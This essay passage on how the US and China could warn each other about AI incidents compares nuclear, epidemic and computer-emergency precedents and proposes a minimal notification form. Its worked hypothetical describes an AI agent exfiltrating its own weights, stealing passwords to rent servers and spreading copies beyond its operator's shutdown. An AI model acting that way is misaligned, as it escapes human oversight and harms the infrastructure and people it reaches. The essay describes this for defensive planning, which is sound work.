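**Chinese secrecy and data law.** A Chinese engineer who phones an American agency about an incident could break several laws. The State Secrets Law covers science and technology as well as defence. Since May 2024 it has protected "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if it leaked. Under the Data Security Law, nobody may give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement body without official approval, and "important data" needs a security assessment before it leaves the country.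 Rules issued in 2021 prohibit sharing undisclosed software vulnerabilities with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered a dangerous flaw in Log4j, free software used around the world, and told the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry then suspended the company from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry as well. After that, Chinese companies are unlikely to warn foreigners on their own initiative.

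These laws are a smaller obstacle for the Chinese government, which can approve the release of its own information, but approval takes time. Beijing could avoid the delay by approving a fixed form in advance and letting named officials send it without asking again, as long as it contains no personal data or company logs. China has also proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, partly to address the risk that AI escapes control. The ministries responsible say the controls would still allow normal international exchanges, and an explicit exemption would make clear that this includes emergency warnings.

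**American secrecy.** US officials face legal limits too. A federal statute makes it a crime for them to disclose companies' trade secrets without authorisation, and what intelligence agencies know about an incident is often classified. A warning that an American model has escaped could also reveal to Beijing what the model can do, which defences it got past and how little its developer understood about it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), thinks both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that bold joint action is difficult because they value AI so much for competition.

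A useful warning can leave most of this out. The recipient needs to know how to recognise the agent on its networks and how to stop it, but not how the developer trained it. Cybersecurity agencies already publish such warnings with the classified details removed. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes.

The American and Chinese space agencies have done something similar. American law has largely barred NASA from bilateral work with China since 2011, yet in 2021 the two countries exchanged data on the orbits of their Mars probes to avoid a collision. In October 2025 a NASA official said that China's space agency had, for the first time, contacted NASA about a possible collision between satellites and offered to move its own. The comparison is helpful but makes warning each other about AI accidents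 look easier than it is, because anyone with a good telescope can track a satellite, while an accident inside a laboratory may be invisible from outside.

An escaped AI agent could rent servers in one country with a password stolen in another and attack a company in a third. The victim would see an intrusion and might reasonably suspect a foreign intelligence service. If the target is a power grid, the mistake could lead to retaliation, a danger that both Xiao and LaRoche describe.

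This is a reason to send a warning early, before anyone has identified the source. The sender can state that an agent is spreading, that its origin is unknown, and that the sender has no evidence of a government behind it. But a government that had launched an attack could send the same notice to disguise it, so the recipient should not treat a warning as proof of innocence. The recipient can check the technical details against its own logs, and can still investigate who was responsible after disconnecting the affected machines.

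The recipient of a warning might use it to its own advantage. For example, a notice that describes an unrepaired software flaw could help the recipient's hackers as much as its defenders. Some Western security researchers suspect that China's 2021 rules give its intelligence services early knowledge of such flaws. The US government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to keep secret for its own use. Neither side can therefore assume that the other would use a warning only to make repairs.

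The sender can reduce this risk by describing the agent's behaviour and leaving out the flaw until the software's maker has a fix. This makes the warning slightly less useful, since the recipient can block that behaviour but won't know which flaw to fix. If the agent is already using the flaw against thousands of computers, secrecy has little value left and the sender should disclose the flaw.

Either government could also exploit the channel politically. It might publish a private warning to embarrass the other, cite the warning as a reason for sanctions, or send a false alarm to make the other take valuable systems offline. They can agree in writing that a notification is not an admission of fault and that neither will publish it without consent, but nobody can enforce that agreement. The main protection is that a government that abuses the channel will probably stop receiving warnings.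 This deterrent is stronger if the channel is used regularly, because a government then has more to lose.

### Nuclear accidents, epidemics and computer emergencies

Governments have warned one another about other dangers for decades. The table compares the rules for nuclear accidents and epidemics with the looser practice of national computer emergency teams, which coordinate the technical response to cyberattacks.

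| | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | International Health Regulations (2005) | Computer emergency teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another state | An event that may become an international public health emergency | The team's own judgement |
| Sender | The state responsible for the facility or activity | A national contact office | Any national team |
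| Receiver | States that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | World Health Organization (WHO) | A counterpart team or a group of teams |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessment | Usually none |
| Fine for silence | None | None | None |

**The nuclear convention.** The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. States adopted the convention five months later, and both China and the United States are parties. A state must report the accident's time, nature and, where appropriate, exact location. It must then share what it knows about the cause, the likely spread of radioactive material and the protective measures it has taken. Each state must name a contact point available at all hours.

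Two features of the convention would suit AI. First, a state must warn others of an accident that may affect another country, even if no one there has been hurt yet. Second, notification is voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons, which allowed the nuclear powers to join without committing to report them. China, the United States and the other three recognised nuclear powers have nonetheless said they intend to report such accidents. An AI agreement could similarly leave out military systems at first and still cover most commercial agents.

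The convention depends heavily on states being honest. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium-106. French scientists traced it to the southern Urals region, but Russia denied responsibility and no state sent a notification of the release. Neighbouring countries could at least measure the cloud themselves. They have no equally reliable way to detect AI incidents, since an escaped agent's network traffic can look like that of a human hacker or an ordinary program. A government also knows where its reactors are, but it may not know which experiments an AI laboratory is currently running.

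The health regulations deal better with uncertainty. A state that learns of an outbreak answers four questions: whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it is likely to spread internationally, and whether it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the state has to notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment, even if it doesn't know the cause. The first three questions would need few changes for AI, and the fourth could ask whether other countries are likely to cut network connections.

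The regulations also allow the WHO to act on news reports and other unofficial sources. It can ask a state to verify them, and the state must give an initial reply within 24 hours. China took longer at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The WHO picked up reports of pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and asked China for information on 1 January, which Chinese officials provided on 3 January. The request still created a record of the delay and gave the WHO a reason to press for more information. A similar right to ask would be valuable for AI, because outsiders often notice an agent before its developer does.

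An honest warning can also harm the country that gives it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days many governments had banned travellers from southern Africa. If a country warned others about an escaped AI agent, they might block its cloud companies. Countries that receive a warning should therefore limit their response to the affected servers and accounts, and end it when the danger has passed.

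The 24-hour limit is too long for software, especially since it starts only after an assessment that may take another 48 hours. The United States is also unlikely to send reports about its leading companies to a new world body, since it left the WHO in January 2026 and its administration rejects global governance of AI. A direct exchange between governments is more realistic for now.

**Computer emergency teams** are the closest precedent, because they already handle intrusions, stolen passwords and malicious software. China's national team, CNCERT/CC, belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association with many American members. In 2011 it signed a memorandum with the Japanese and South Korean teams on handling serious incidents jointly, and the three have met regularly since, despite frequent political quarrels between their governments. Such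 teams mark each message with a colour to show how widely the recipient may share it, which would ease the fear that a warning will be made public.

China and the United States tried a more formal version in 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi agreed that each country would respond promptly to the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and that a hotline would handle requests that ran into difficulty. Ministers met several times, and a successor dialogue met in October 2017 but does not appear to have met again. The agreement depended heavily on political attention, and there was too little routine work to sustain it when relations worsened.

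Politics also affects technical teams. In December 2024 CNCERT/CC publicly accused American intelligence of hacking two Chinese technology organisations. It can still exchange urgent warnings, but American recipients will read them with suspicion. Technical teams also have limited authority. They can tell a company which address to block, but they can't order a developer to stop an experiment or assure a foreign government that an intrusion wasn't an attack. To do either, they need a link to someone who can speak for the government.

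### Routes beyond Washington and Beijing

The EU has the most developed system for passing warnings between countries. Under its cybersecurity directive, NIS2, a national authority that learns of a significant incident affecting other member states must inform them and the EU's cybersecurity agency without undue delay. For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act uses the existing rapid alert arrangements for unsafe toys, cosmetics and other products. These arrangements work because the member states share laws, courts and a central authority, none of which China and the West share.

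The AI Act also allows the Commission and the member states to share confidential information with foreign regulators, but only under a confidentiality arrangement that gives adequate protection. The EU and China do not appear to have one for AI incidents. The EU could still send China a warning that contained nothing confidential, and this could be a short technical notice. The EU has a practical reason to prepare such a notice, because an agent that spreads from an American laboratory to China may well pass through a European data centre.

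The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 criteria, most of them optional, cover matters such as the harm, the people affected, the economic sector and the type of system. Governments that adopt the criteria can compare their cases, and China could use them without joining the OECD. But the framework was made for reports that analysts collect and study. It has too many questions for the first hour of an emergency, and it does not set up an office to receive urgent messages.

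China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai, and had founded it by September 2026. It could be a useful route for developing countries that rely on Chinese models and have no direct channel to the US government. Its value for warnings between China and the West is doubtful as long as the United States stays outside, and it does not appear to have announced a service for urgent notifications. It could gain trust by first offering a simple technical service, such as a directory of contact points that any country may use.

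Companies can sometimes warn one another faster than governments can. The AI industry started its own exchange, SAFE, in August 2026. In September, OpenAI went further and called on governments and critical infrastructure operators worldwide to set up secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities and threats, according to ABC News. An industry exchange avoids some diplomatic delay because an engineer at one company can tell another company which passwords an agent has stolen. But it does not cover companies that aren't members, and a competitor may learn more from a candid message than the sender intended.

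Both American and Chinese rules would make it difficult for Chinese companies to join an industry exchange. FIRST suspended Huawei in September 2019 because of American export restrictions, even though FIRST's purpose was to improve everyone's security. Chinese members would also have to comply with China's secrecy and vulnerability rules. Washington and Beijing could each issue a narrow exemption for emergency messages. Until they do, companies will probably have to rely on their governments to pass warnings between the two countries.

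### The smallest workable notification

A first agreement could consist of one reporting form and an office in each country to send it. The agreement would focus on effects across borders, as the nuclear convention does, and allow countries to act on incomplete information, as the health regulations do. It would use the technical staff of the computer emergency teams. The US office could be CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, and the Chinese office could be CNCERT/CC, though neither government has said who will run the channel. Each office would copy its messages to a named official who can speak for its government.

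Suppose a company in Seattle is testing an agent that can write software. At 06:00 UTC on a Saturday, staff discover that the agent has copied its own weights out of the test environment. It has used stolen passwords to rent servers in Frankfurt and Singapore and start copies of itself there. Because the copies no longer depend on the company's computers, the company can't switch them off. The company tells CISA at 08:00, and its logs show that one copy has tried to log in to two Chinese cloud services. CISA sends the following notice at 10:30, which is 18:30 in Beijing.

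| Part | Rule | Entry in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An AI agent is acting outside its operator's control and has reached, or is likely to reach, the other country | Met at 08:00, because of the attempted logins |
| Sender | National cybersecurity team | CISA |
| Receiver | Counterpart team, with a copy to a named government official | CNCERT/CC and an official at the foreign ministry |
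| Deadline | 4 hours after the sender has reason to believe the trigger is met | 12:00; sent at 10:30 |
| Field 1: status | Contained, spreading or unknown | Spreading |
| Field 2: behaviour | What the agent is doing, in two sentences | Uses stolen passwords to rent servers and starts copies of itself. No damage to data known |
| Field 3: location | Countries and networks known or suspected | Germany and Singapore confirmed; two Chinese cloud services suspected |
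| Field 4: recognition | Technical signs that a network operator can search for | Four network addresses, a digital fingerprint of the agent's files and the names of six stolen accounts |
| Field 5: containment | What stops the agent, and what to avoid | Block the accounts and disconnect the servers. Save a copy of the disks before deletion |
| Field 6: unknowns | What the sender has not established | Why the agent left the test; whether copies are running in China |
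| Field 7: direction | Any evidence that a person or government directed the agent | None known |
| Field 8: contact | A person available at all hours | Name, telephone number and encrypted address |
| Acknowledgement | 1 hour after sending | Due at 11:30 |
| Update | Every 24 hours until containment | Next due on Sunday at 10:30 |

The form omits the company's name, the model's design and any flaw that has no fix yet. CNCERT/CC doesn't need these details to protect Chinese networks. It may guess who the developer is, but a guess is less useful to a competitor than a technical description. The names of the stolen accounts could count as personal data, so both governments would have to approve that field in advance or replace it with coded identifiers that only the cloud company can read.

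Field 7 is limited to the evidence CISA has, because CISA can't promise that no American agency was involved. It may not know about a secret operation. The official who receives the copy can ask the White House further questions. CISA's statement would not convince a government that already expected an attack, but it would give officials in Beijing another explanation to check before they considered retaliation.

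The recipient only has to acknowledge the message. Beijing might not want to admit that an American agent is running on a Chinese state company's servers, and a duty to share its findings could make it reject the arrangement. It would still have good reason to reply if it found a copy, because the developer in Seattle probably knows best how the agent behaves when someone tries to shut it down. CISA would send the same notice to the German and Singaporean teams, and Germany would have to warn other member states under NIS2 if the incident significantly affected them.

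The four-hour limit is a compromise. An agent can copy itself in minutes, so the sender should use the time only to check that the warning is genuine and fill in the fields it can. If the agent had come from a laboratory in Hangzhou, CNCERT/CC would have the same four hours, starting only when someone told it about the escape. The system would fail if a developer in either country did not report an escape, however well the two offices worked together.

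The offices could practise warning each other at almost no cost. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963, have exchanged test messages every hour for decades. A weekly test would be enough here, with an occasional one on a holiday or in the middle of the night. The tests would show whether anyone reads the inbox. An unread inbox delayed OpenAI's warning to Australia, even though the US and Australia are close allies.
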